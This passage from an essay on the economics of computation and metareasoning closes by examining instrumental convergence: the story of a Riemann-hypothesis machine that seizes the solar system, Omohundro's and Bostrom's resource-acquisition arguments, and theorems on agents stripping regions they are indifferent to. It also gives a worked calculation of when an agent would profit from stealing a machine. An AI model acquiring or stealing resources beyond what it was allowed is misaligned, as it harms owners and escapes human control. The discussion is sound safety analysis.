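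An agent can act by accident without any such ability, and accidents have opposite effects in the two puzzles. If the bettor has a tiny chance of betting by mistake after every clean check, it is sure to bet eventually and expects almost 100 units. If Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one, she is almost certain to take infinitely many, a point that Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

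### Decisions that no machine can finish on time

Whichever remedy it uses, the agent must still pick one plan from many acceptable ones. Arntzenius and colleagues do not consider this a new problem. People already choose between equally good things, and Buridan's ass, hungry and placed between two equal bales of hay, will go to one of them rather than starve. However, Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical system can be guaranteed to make such a choice within a fixed time.

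Lamport's proof puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there. If it starts anywhere else, its position an hour later depends on where it started. Lamport assumes that this dependence is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position. As we move the starting point from 0 to 1, the later position must also go from 0 to 1 without jumping, so some starting points leave the ass between the bales after an hour. The same argument holds for any fixed time, even one long enough for the ass to starve. In general, no system can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity.

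A rule such as going left whenever it can't decide doesn't solve the ass's problem, because the ass must then decide whether it can decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. Lamport argues that random disturbances don't solve it either. They make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball balanced as to knock it off.

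The principle matters for computers, which have to notice signals that can arrive at any moment from devices such as keyboards. If a signal arrives just as the computer checks for it, a wire that should be at 0 or 5 volts may be at 2.5, and different circuits may read it differently. Engineers allow extra time, because in a well-designed circuit the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. Most steps in a computer don't have this problem, because their inputs always lie in one of two separate ranges.

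The bettor can safely compare its credence with a stored threshold because its credence takes separate values, such as 0.949 and 0.974. A deadline is more troublesome because the time at which a result arrives varies continuously. If a check finishes at about the moment when the agent must bet, the agent has to decide whether the result arrived in time, and it could get stuck on that decision. It can make this risk negligible by ignoring results that arrive in the last second, but some risk remains because it still has to decide which results those are.

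Lamport mentions two ways round the principle. A system can take as long as it needs to decide, like a driver who stops in front of a tree in the middle of the road to decide which side to pass it on. Or it can mix the options instead of choosing one, like someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and has half of each. If the bettor could split its stake equally between "true" and "false", it would get 50 units for certain, 20 fewer than it expects from betting on "true" at once.

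The proof assumes continuity, which no experiment can establish because every measurement has limited precision. Lamport argues that one quantum device that seems to escape the principle is still bound by it, but he has no general proof for quantum mechanics. He concludes only that decisions may occasionally take much longer than expected.

### Acting and thinking at the same time

In all these problems, acting ends the waiting, but many agents can act and go on thinking, like the one that wanted its lamp to match the conjecture. Horvitz studied this as *continual computation*, in which a program spends its idle time on problems it is likely to face later. Suppose a program assigns probability 0.6 to the next question being A and 0.3 to its being B, and each takes ten seconds to answer. Each idle second spent on A will save the user 0.6 seconds on average, against 0.3 for B, so the program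 should finish A before starting B. It doesn't have to decide when to stop thinking and act, because it responds when a question arrives and thinks the rest of the time.

The bet also becomes easy if the agent can change it. Suppose the agent can keep checking and switch its bet at any time without penalty, and only its final bet counts. It should bet "true" immediately, go on checking, and switch if it finds a counterexample. It is then certain to end up with the right bet, so the plan is worth 100 units, the most any plan can be worth. If the conjecture is true, the agent thinks forever, but this does it no harm because it has already acted.

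If the agent must pay a fee to switch its bet, the dilemma returns on a smaller scale. With a fee of 10 units, betting "true" at once and switching if necessary is worth 97. Running n checks before the first bet raises this to 100 − 3/2ⁿ, so again one more check is always better and no plan is best. But waiting can gain the agent at most 0.3 times the fee, which here is 3 units, so it loses little by betting immediately. When the fee reaches 100, switching is pointless, and the agent faces the original bet again, with all 30 units at stake.

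## What is more computing power worth, and should it come first?

More computing power affects the agent in the bet only by making its checks cheaper. Suppose the 2 units it pays for a check are the cost of running its machine, and a new machine can do the same work for a hundredth of that, or 0.02 units. The new machine is worth the increase in the value of the agent's whole plan, including any checks it runs only because they are now cheaper.

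### The worth of a faster machine

Before costs, a plan of up to n checks is worth 100 − 30/2ⁿ, as with free checks. If the conjecture is true, the agent runs all n checks. If it is false, the agent stops at the first counterexample, and it runs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … checks on average, with n terms in the sum, which comes to 2(1 − 1/2ⁿ). Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 and charging c units per check, the plan is worth

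100 − 30/2ⁿ − c × [0.7n + 0.6(1 − 1/2ⁿ)].

At 2 units per check, the best plan is still up to four checks, worth 91.4. At 0.02 units per check, the best plan is up to 11 checks. The agent runs 8.3 checks on average, which use 0.17 units in total, and the plan is worth 99.8. The faster machine is therefore worth 8.42 units. Of these, 6.66 come from running the old plan with fewer units per check, and the other 1.76 come from the seven additional checks, which catch more false conjectures.

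More computing power is worth at most 8.6 units to the agent here, because no bet pays more than 100 units and the agent already expects 91.4.

Most of this gain comes early:

| Price of a check | Most checks | Value of the plan | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 91.40 | |
| 0.2 | 7 | 98.67 | 7.27 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 99.82 | 1.15 |
| 0.002 | 14 | 99.98 | 0.16 |

Reducing the cost of computation can also gain an agent nothing. The first check gains the agent only 15 units, so it bets at once whether a check costs 40 units or 20. An agent that cannot learn anything by computing, such as one that received the conjecture in an unbreakable code, gains nothing however far the cost falls.

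The ceiling on what more computing power is worth is higher when thinking makes slower progress. Suppose the chance that a problem is still undetected after n checks is 0.3/(n + 1). If each check subtracts 2 units of value, the best plan is worth 87.2 units. A machine that reduces the subtraction to 0.02 units per check is then worth 11.5 units, and the ceiling is 12.8.

If the agent can buy the machine at any time, it should buy it before the first check or not at all. Suppose the machine costs 6 units. If the agent runs one check first and buys only if it finds no counterexample, it has a 0.15 chance of saving the 6 units, which is worth 0.9 on average. But that check costs 1.98 units more than it would on the new machine. Waiting is worse even if the machine costs 8.42 units, the highest price the agent would accept, because the average saving is still only 1.26. Later checks are even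 less likely to find a counterexample, so there is less reason to wait for them. If the first check had an even chance of settling the question, the agent should run it before spending 6 units on a machine.

### What removes the ceiling

The machine's value has a ceiling because the agent faces one bet with a limited payoff. If the agent faces a hundred such bets on unrelated conjectures, the machine is worth 842 units instead of 8.42. If the agent can keep working through an endless list of bets, there is no limit to what the machine could be worth, although it is still worth less than 8.6 units per bet.

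The ceiling also disappears if the payoff grows with the number of questions the agent answers. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit for each conjecture it settles, and every conjecture takes the same amount of computing. Then twice the compute earns twice the payoff, and the last machine is worth as much as the first. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), on what advanced civilisations would do with their resources, assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources in some similar way. A civilisation that wants happiness could run more happy minds, and one that wants knowledge could process and store more of it.

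This assumption is plausible for goals that add up over many minds or many discoveries, but it doesn't establish how much each further resource is worth. If each conjecture on the list takes twice as much computing as the one before, doubling the compute settles only about one more. The total value still has no limit, but a thousandfold increase in compute adds only about ten units. If each conjecture is also worth half as much as the one before, the total value is limited again. Sandberg and colleagues themselves mention that civilisations with limited goals might be content to stay at home with the resources they have.

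An agent can also keep wanting compute because it has no other use for it. Running a check means giving up whatever the same resources would otherwise bring. If the agent could rent out its machine for 2 units per check, it gives up 2 units each time it checks. If nobody wants to rent the machine and the agent has no other goal, it gives up nothing. One more check before betting then always improves the plan, so the agent never has enough compute, even though the total value of its computing is still capped at 8.6 units.

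Most of the world's computers were idle at any given moment in 2001, according to Horvitz's *Principles and applications of continual computation* (2001). The gain from using idle time to prepare for likely questions is also limited. In the earlier example of continual computation, twenty idle seconds are enough to prepare the answers to both questions, A and B, which saves the user 9 seconds on average. A twenty-first second saves nothing, because the remaining probability of 0.1 belongs to questions that are not on the program's list, and it cannot prepare for those. More idle time helps only if the program can also add questions to its list.

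### Waiting for better machines

If machines are improving quickly, an agent may do better to wait before buying one. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) is partly a joke, but its calculation of how long to wait is sound. It assumes that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a common statement of Moore's law.

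Suppose a job would take N months on a machine bought today. If the agent waits s months and then buys, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term and shortens the second by about 1/26, because a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by about 1/26 each month. So another month of waiting finishes the job sooner only if the job would still take more than about 26 months (18/ln 2, or 25.97) on the machine then available. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine should start now.

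For a longer job, the agent should wait until the job would take exactly 26 months. That happens after 26 × ln(N/26) months, so the job finishes after

26 × [1 + ln(N/26)] months.

For a job that would take ten years today, N is 120. The agent should wait about 40 months and then compute for 26, finishing after 66 months instead of 120. A job of a hundred years should start after about eight years and finish after ten and a half. The gain is small for shorter jobs. A job that would take 41 months today should start in a year, which finishes it only about three months earlier than starting at once.

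The calculation relies on steady progress. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the misuse of computer simulation, repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Space travel raises the same problem, because a faster probe launched later may overtake a slow one launched today. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) reports Kennedy's 2006 finding that the total of waiting and travel time has a minimum if speeds grow exponentially. But no probe can exceed the speed of light, so growth must slow as speeds approach that limit, which weakens the reason to wait. An agent waiting for faster computers should likewise stop waiting once it expects little further improvement.

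The agent also needs to know how long the job is. If it doesn't know, it can use the average length, because the expected finishing time depends on N only through its average. For a job that is equally likely to need 10 or 120 months, the average is 65, and the agent should wait about 24 months before starting. This doesn't work for the bet's counterexample search, which has a 0.7 chance of never ending, so its expected finishing time is infinite no matter when the agent starts.

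A deadline makes the problem solvable again, even if the agent doesn't know how long the search would take. Suppose the agent must bet in ten years and can buy one machine before then. A machine bought after s months runs for 120 − s months, and it does the most work if the agent buys it 26 months before the deadline. It then does about eight times as much work as a machine bought today and run for all ten years. If each check on today's machine would use up 2 units of value, a check on the later machine uses up about 0.25, and the plan's value rises from 91.4 to 98.4.

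### Do AI developers wait?

The same trade-off applies to companies that train large AI models. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer with a fixed budget and deadline in *The longest training run*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the best training run lasts 1/g, which is the 26-month rule with a different growth rate. They estimate that g was 0.281 per year for hardware, so a run should last at most about 3.6 years.

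Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to start late, and they shorten the best run:

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

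The last figure is longer because a developer that can spend new money during the run doesn't have to wait for it. Using later estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold and algorithms threefold each year, Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold per year, and on that trend it would reach the limit around 2027.

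Developers don't seem to make this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* (2023) examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a chip released about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Some researchers, when asked, said that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within most of the predicted limits, but there are other reasons to expect short runs. In a reply, a researcher at Epoch agreed that developers mostly weigh a better model against the drawbacks of releasing it later, but still expected a limit of about a year.

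According to the study, a developer can also keep using its chips after the run, so a late purchase isn't wasted, whereas the calculation charges the whole price to a single job. A developer that rents chips has even more reason to delay, since it could rent a very large number shortly before the deadline, to the extent that the job can be split among them.

Early purchases do lose value. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 38% per year, so if an agent buys a chip a year before it starts training, the chip is worth only about 72% of its price by then.

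### When the agent must build the machines itself

In all these cases, someone else improves the machines while the agent waits. An agent that had to make its own would gain nothing by waiting, but it could use the machines it has to build more. The rule then determines how long it should build before starting the job.

Suppose a machine can build a copy of itself in 26 months, and every copy can do the same. A fleet that only builds doubles every 18 months, the doubling time Gottbrath and colleagues used for computer speeds. The agent starts with one machine and a job that would take that machine ten years, and the job can be split among any number of machines. In a month, a machine can either do one month of work or build 1/26 of a new machine, which would have to run for 26 months to do the same work. So the agent should build as long as more than 26 months remain before the job is done,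 then put every machine on the job. It builds for 40 months, reaches about 4.6 machines, and finishes 66 months after it started.

The numbers are the same as for waiting, but here the agent has good reason to acquire compute first. The result depends on how fast the machines can be copied. If copying takes ten years instead of 26 months, the agent should start the job at once, because no copy could save as much time as it took to build. The agent also has to find the materials and energy, which have other uses and may run out. If there is only enough for three machines, it should build for about 29 months and compute for 40, finishing after 69 months, only about three months later than without the limit.

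Building its own machines also doesn't make the agent's job safer or its answer more useful. If the agent wanted its lamp to match the conjecture, it could still switch the lamp on today. But if there is an early counterexample, building first would delay finding it. An agent with both easy and hard questions should therefore answer the easy ones before it starts building.

### What a computation must cost

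Physics sets a lower limit on the price of some computations, and it depends on temperature. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer that erases one bit of memory must release at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, the bit might have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. This reduces the disorder, or *entropy*, of the memory, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy must go somewhere else. If it goes into the surroundings as heat, the amount of heat is proportional to their temperature.

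At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, erasing a billion gigabytes would take about as much energy as lifting an apple two centimetres. Real computers use far more, so the limit matters only for an agent whose machines come close to it.

Colder surroundings lower the limit. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, a paper on detecting the waste heat of alien computers, calculates that a computer at 10 K could erase about thirty times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. An agent can reach such temperatures by moving away from its star, without waiting. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object settles at about 12 K. But cold objects radiate heat slowly. A computer at 12 K needs 425 square metres of radiator to shed one watt, compared with about 0.001 square metres at room temperature. So cold computing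 suits an agent short of energy, while one short of building material does better to compute close to the star, where it is hot.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues apply Landauer's limit to when an agent computes instead of where. The background radiation is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a final temperature of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the accelerating expansion. An agent that saves its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy at that time would allow more computation than converting the mass of the observable universe today.

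One objection is that a computer doesn't have to erase anything. It can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, so that its memory returns to its original state. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed this in 1973. Sandberg and colleagues accept this but point out that machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the faulty bit. So the agent has to erase some bits, and its energy will eventually run out.

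According to the aestivation hypothesis, a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should first expand to secure raw materials and then *aestivate*, or lie dormant, as some animals do through a hot summer. It would leave machines to guard its resources from others in the meantime. This could explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

This looks like the wine that improves forever, a problem they call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". But the universe eventually reaches a final temperature, after which the agent gains nothing by waiting and should start to compute. Even then it should compute slowly, because its own heat warms it. In their model, an agent that uses energy a sixteenth as fast can erase twice as many bits in total.

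Waiting this long makes sense only if the agent is almost certain to keep its resources. The amount of computation per joule grows by about 5% per billion years. If the agent's yearly risk of losing everything is greater than about one in 20 billion, it expects more computation by starting now. It also does better to start now if it discounts the future by more than 5% per billion years. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would have minimised its risks, and that a sleeping civilisation wouldn't experience the delay. Sleeping may remove the impatience, but the agent could still lose its resources while it sleeps.

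The argument also works only if the value of the goal has no upper limit. For the agent in the bet, making computation 10³⁰ times as efficient would raise the plan's value from 91.4 to just under 100, but a hundredfold improvement would be enough to reach 99.8. The agent would have no reason to wait a trillion years for the remaining 0.2 units.

### Does the cold really make computing cheaper?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the agent gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. Landauer's limit applies when the agent releases the heat into the background radiation, but it can put the entropy elsewhere. The resource it uses up is *negentropy*, the difference between the most entropy a system could hold and the entropy it has now. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any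 temperature.

Suppose an agent has two insulated tanks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs 1 joule to warm by 1 K. An engine running between them can power bit erasures and move the entropy into the colder tank until both are at 250 K. Their entropy has then risen by ln(250/400) + ln(250/100), or about 0.446 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²² bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of outer space. The energy is also still in the tanks, so the agent can use it again when space is colder. Each bit erased this way now leaves one fewer to erase later, whereas releasing heat into the background today would use up energy that could later erase 10³⁰ times as many.

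The present universe is full of temperature differences, for example between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent has no reason to wait as long as some of these differences remain within its reach.

At that point the agent would start to benefit from waiting. Suppose everything it owns is at 8 K and the background cools from 8 K to 1 K. If the agent acts each time the background temperature halves, it gets three small amounts of work from small temperature differences. If it waits for 1 K and then acts once, it can erase more than five times as many bits. If it acts more often than at each halving, it gets even less work, and almost none if it acts continuously.

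Bennett and colleagues argue that even then, the agent could avoid waiting while it can still find more matter. It could build a large insulated container to trap some of today's radiation and use that radiation as another tank. The radiation's entropy would stay in the container instead of escaping into space, so the agent could still benefit from it later. The agent would again have an incentive to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach.

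This reply seems right about the present universe, and it shows that Sandberg and colleagues' multiplier of 10³⁰ depends on an assumption about where the entropy goes. But the argument it answers was informal, so Bennett and colleagues had to construct the model themselves, although Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his reasoning fairly. Bennett and colleagues also acknowledge that both their model and Sandberg's treat the background radiation as an unlimited store for heat, and that a more realistic model might undermine both conclusions. Garrett, who wants to search for civilisations that are computing now, describes the case for waiting as disputed, and adds that even a sleeping civilisation would need some machines running to watch over its resources.

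The two sides disagree about when an agent with a goal of this kind should spend resources, but agree that it should secure them early. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it must do so before it sleeps. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter already at the same temperature as its surroundings that would otherwise be useless to it.

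## Would such an agent be driven to take computing power?

The debate about the cooling universe concerned civilisations whose goals always benefit from more computation. It is less clear whether an agent that only wants to settle a conjecture would also seek more computing power. In a well-known story, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the world and uses up the Earth to build computers for the search.

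### Where the story comes from

Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does so, but it cites a 2010 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig rather than anything Minsky wrote. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, says only that the idea may have originated with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) without naming Minsky. In his version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Minsky may have told the story first, but these sources don't lead back to his own words.

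According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Bostrom used the story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His machine turns the solar system into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He called this kind of failure *infrastructure profusion*, in which the agent fills the space it can reach with equipment for its goal and destroys what people value as a side effect.

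The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, limits how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates. It no longer works as an example of a problem that nobody can settle, because on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed it the next day.

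### The general argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving oneself, protecting oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources. His standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, he argues that the robot will try to acquire more computing resources to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources.

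Bostrom generalised this in his 2012 paper as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals, such as better thinking and more resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

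Omohundro's conditional is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us how often more resources would help or what might outweigh them. To reach the conclusion that an agent will take all the compute it can get, we need five claims:

1. More compute would make the agent more likely to reach its goal.
2. The agent has no cheaper way to get the same improvement.
3. Taking the compute costs the agent less than it gains.
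4. Nothing else the agent wants counts against taking it.
5. The goal never counts as finished, so the agent always has a use for more.

### Does more compute help, and is there a cheaper way?

A mathematical goal is the clearest case in which compute helps, because an agent can reach it by computing alone. But even here, Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. If knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, the agent may prefer to know less. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker may have no reason to use compute to make its credences coherent.

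More compute may also help much less than better ideas. A program that looks for a proof by trying every possible text does twice as much work for each extra bit of length, so a machine a thousand times as fast would reach proofs only about ten bits longer in the same time. No computer made from the solar system could find a proof of 17 million lines this way. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof for about six weeks, with Alpöge directing the search towards certain ideas and Claude developing the arguments. The machine in the story would have done better to look for a good method before looking for more matter.

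A better method can also reduce the value of extra compute. Suppose the agent in the bet improves its checks so that each one finds a counterexample to a false conjecture three times out of four instead of half the time, for the same 2 units. It then runs at most two checks, and its plan is worth 94.6 units instead of 91.4. Unlimited free compute could add at most 5.4 units, down from 8.6.

A faster method weakens an agent's reason to take computing power when it has one question to answer, but can strengthen that reason when it has an unlimited number. For example, if an agent earns 1 unit for every conjecture it settles, a method that works twice as fast makes every machine worth twice as much to it.

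### What does taking compute cost?

Suppose the agent in the bet can steal the machine that makes its checks a hundred times cheaper, raising the value of its plan from 91.4 units to 99.8. If the owner catches it, it loses everything, including the chance to bet, so stealing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8.4%. Once it has the machine, even unlimited free compute would add less than 0.2 units, so it should refuse any further theft with more than a 0.18% chance of failure.

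The agent becomes more cautious as it gains compute, but this protects other people only if theft is risky. Bostrom expects that a very advanced agent with no serious rivals would eventually have to give up almost nothing to acquire more resources. It could launch one probe that copies itself using materials it finds, and the copies could gradually settle much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to compute better ways of running the planet or to defend it. The gains might shrink, but he argues that expansion could continue as long as it also required less and less sacrifice.

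Bostrom argues that discounting the future need not make an agent stop expanding, even though distant resources arrive late, because the agent also discounts the resources it will use to launch later probes. If it values things a century from now at a tenth of their present value, it applies that discount both to the resources used to launch a probe then and to those the probe will bring in, so the comparison between them stays the same.

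Bostrom also gives cases where taking resources would not be worthwhile. An agent without advanced technology may use up more resources in acquiring new ones than it gains. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. If an agent is unsure whether powerful rivals exist, its best strategy is hard to work out, and he says we don't yet fully understand such cases.

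Some critics argue that an agent could get resources more easily by cooperating than by taking them. Two of them, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, think that intelligent systems would behave ethically because they benefit from collaboration and trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as trade brings in more than force would. It is reasonable to assume that trade would bring in more for a machine about as powerful as its trading partners, but not for one far more powerful than all of humanity.

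The physicist Frank Tipler raised a different objection, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere would still take the Earth's unless doing so used up more resources than it gained. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds on average about ten times that much chemical energy per square metre. Their answer is convincing for an agent that can always use more resources, but Tipler's objection has more force for the agent in the bet, which has almost nothing left to gain once it has one good machine.

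### A model in which agents strip whatever they don't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a version of the argument. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require the agent to assign certain resources to the region, and actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent considers every plan its resources allow and follows the best.

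Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that every state of the region has the same utility for it. Suppose also that it can take resources from the region without any lasting loss, as when solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove two results:

- If the best plan leaves enough resources spare to do this, some equally good plan takes resources from the region.
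- If the resources from the region would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without any additional resources, every best plan takes some.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains 0000, and doesn't care about region B, which contains four bits of any kind. Without B, it must destroy two of A's bits to set the other two to 1. With B, it can destroy B's four bits and set all four of A's to 1.

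If region A starts as 1110 instead, the agent needs to burn only one of B's bits to get all the 1s it can have. The other three bits of B are then useless to it, so burning them is as good as leaving them alone, and the model doesn't determine which the agent will do. Indifference alone therefore doesn't make the agent strip a region; it must also have a use for what it takes.

A third theorem shows that an agent that cares a little about the region will still take resources if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region. Suppose the agent in the bet counts taking other people's machines as a loss of 9 units. Since unlimited compute is worth at most 8.6 units to it, it will never take them. An agent with the same penalty that earns 1 unit per conjecture will take them as soon as they would settle ten more conjectures. A fixed penalty can therefore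 restrain an agent only if its goal is limited.

Yudkowsky makes a related point about the Riemann story. If an AI wants to prove the hypothesis because a person asked it to, killing that person would defeat its purpose. The catastrophe happens only if proving the hypothesis is the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. In that case, even an extremely small gain from taking the solar system may be enough to make the AI do it, because it has no other concern to weigh against that gain.

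The theorems assume that the agent knows exactly how the universe will respond to its actions and can find the best plan without effort. Because it never has to think, it has no use for compute except as material for something else. The theorems also place the agent outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise both limitations. They suggest that agents with limited abilities might have further instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power or learning facts that are hard to compute, and leave this to future work. The theory of metareasoning can fill part of this gap by putting a value on compute for an agent that must think, though the bet shows that this value may be small.

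### Is the goal ever finished?

The agent in the toy universe can see that every bit is a 1, but a real agent is rarely so sure that it has achieved its goal. Bostrom uses this uncertainty to argue that even a very modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips and has just made them. There is a small chance that it miscounted or that one is faulty, so it can use extra resources to check, then check again, then build more equipment for further checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking unless another action has higher expected utility.

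The same applies to a proof. After programs had checked Alpöge's proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was right, according to PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math's Most Infamous Unsolved Problem*. Suppose an agent gets 100 units for having a correct proof and thinks there is a 1% chance that its proof contains an error. Each recheck has an even chance of finding an error if there is one, and the agent can then repair it. The first recheck raises the agent's expected reward by 0.5 units, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.13 and the fourth by 0.06. If the agent loses 0.1 units for each recheck, it should stop after three. If it loses nothing by rechecking and has nothing else to do, it should never stop.

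Bostrom's argument therefore shows that the gain from more checking never reaches zero, but not that it is large. After three clean rechecks, all further checking combined is worth only 0.13 units to this agent. The agent would stop checking if it had a use for its machines worth more than that, or any concern for the people who own the matter that more checking would require.

The argument also assumes that each check can find errors that earlier ones missed. If all the checking programs share a fault, running them a million more times will not remove the doubt it causes. Independent programs written with different methods checked the Riemann proof, which limits this risk. An agent might always be able to design another kind of check, but some of its doubts might be impossible to test, such as whether it has understood its own goal.

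Some goals avoid the problem. Yudkowsky describes *once-off goals*, such as having once made 32 paperclips, which no later event can undo after the agent has fulfilled them. The agent would still have to be certain that it had succeeded, but after that nothing it did would make any difference to the goal. He isn't sure how such an agent would behave, and suggests that it might go quiet, keep pursuing some leftover instrumental goal, or act at random.

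### Would stopping at "good enough" help?

An obvious answer to Bostrom is to build an agent that stops once it is sure enough, which is Simon's satisficing again. Suppose the agent in the bet accepts any plan with an expected payoff of at least 90 units. Running up to four checks has an expected payoff of 91.4, so the agent can accept that plan and then bet without trying to reduce its remaining doubt.

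But stealing the faster machine first may qualify too, since that plan could be worth 99.8 units minus the loss from the risk. Under the rule, the agent may leave other people's machines alone, but it doesn't have to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly object that an agent could reliably meet its standard by building a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without any such limit.

We could also require the agent to choose, among the plans that are good enough, the one that uses the least compute. In the bet, it would then run up to three checks, a plan worth 91.0 units, and wouldn't touch anyone else's machine. This works only if the agent can reach the standard on its present machine. If the standard is 95 units, it can't, because the best plan on that machine is worth 91.4. The rule would then push the agent to get a better machine.

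An agent that must choose whatever makes success most likely has no definite stopping point, even if its goal is as modest as making 32 paperclips. The designer must therefore limit both the goal and how hard the agent tries to be sure of achieving it, for example by having the agent stop when its credence in success passes 0.99.

### Objections from philosophers

Omohundro's argument is about sufficiently advanced systems, and about tendencies that designers could counteract. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, overstates it by taking him to claim that for AI systems of the kind we already have, the goal always justifies the means.

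Other critics accept that AI systems might pursue goals single-mindedly, but doubt that many goals lead to the same instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

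One reply is that more compute often does give an agent more choices later. A more important reply is that people don't choose an AI's goals at random. Someone who wants a proof will build an agent that looks for proofs, and that agent has a use for compute regardless of what agents with random desires would do. Gallow's result is a good reason not to assume that every advanced agent will want resources, but it doesn't settle the question for an agent whose goal we know.

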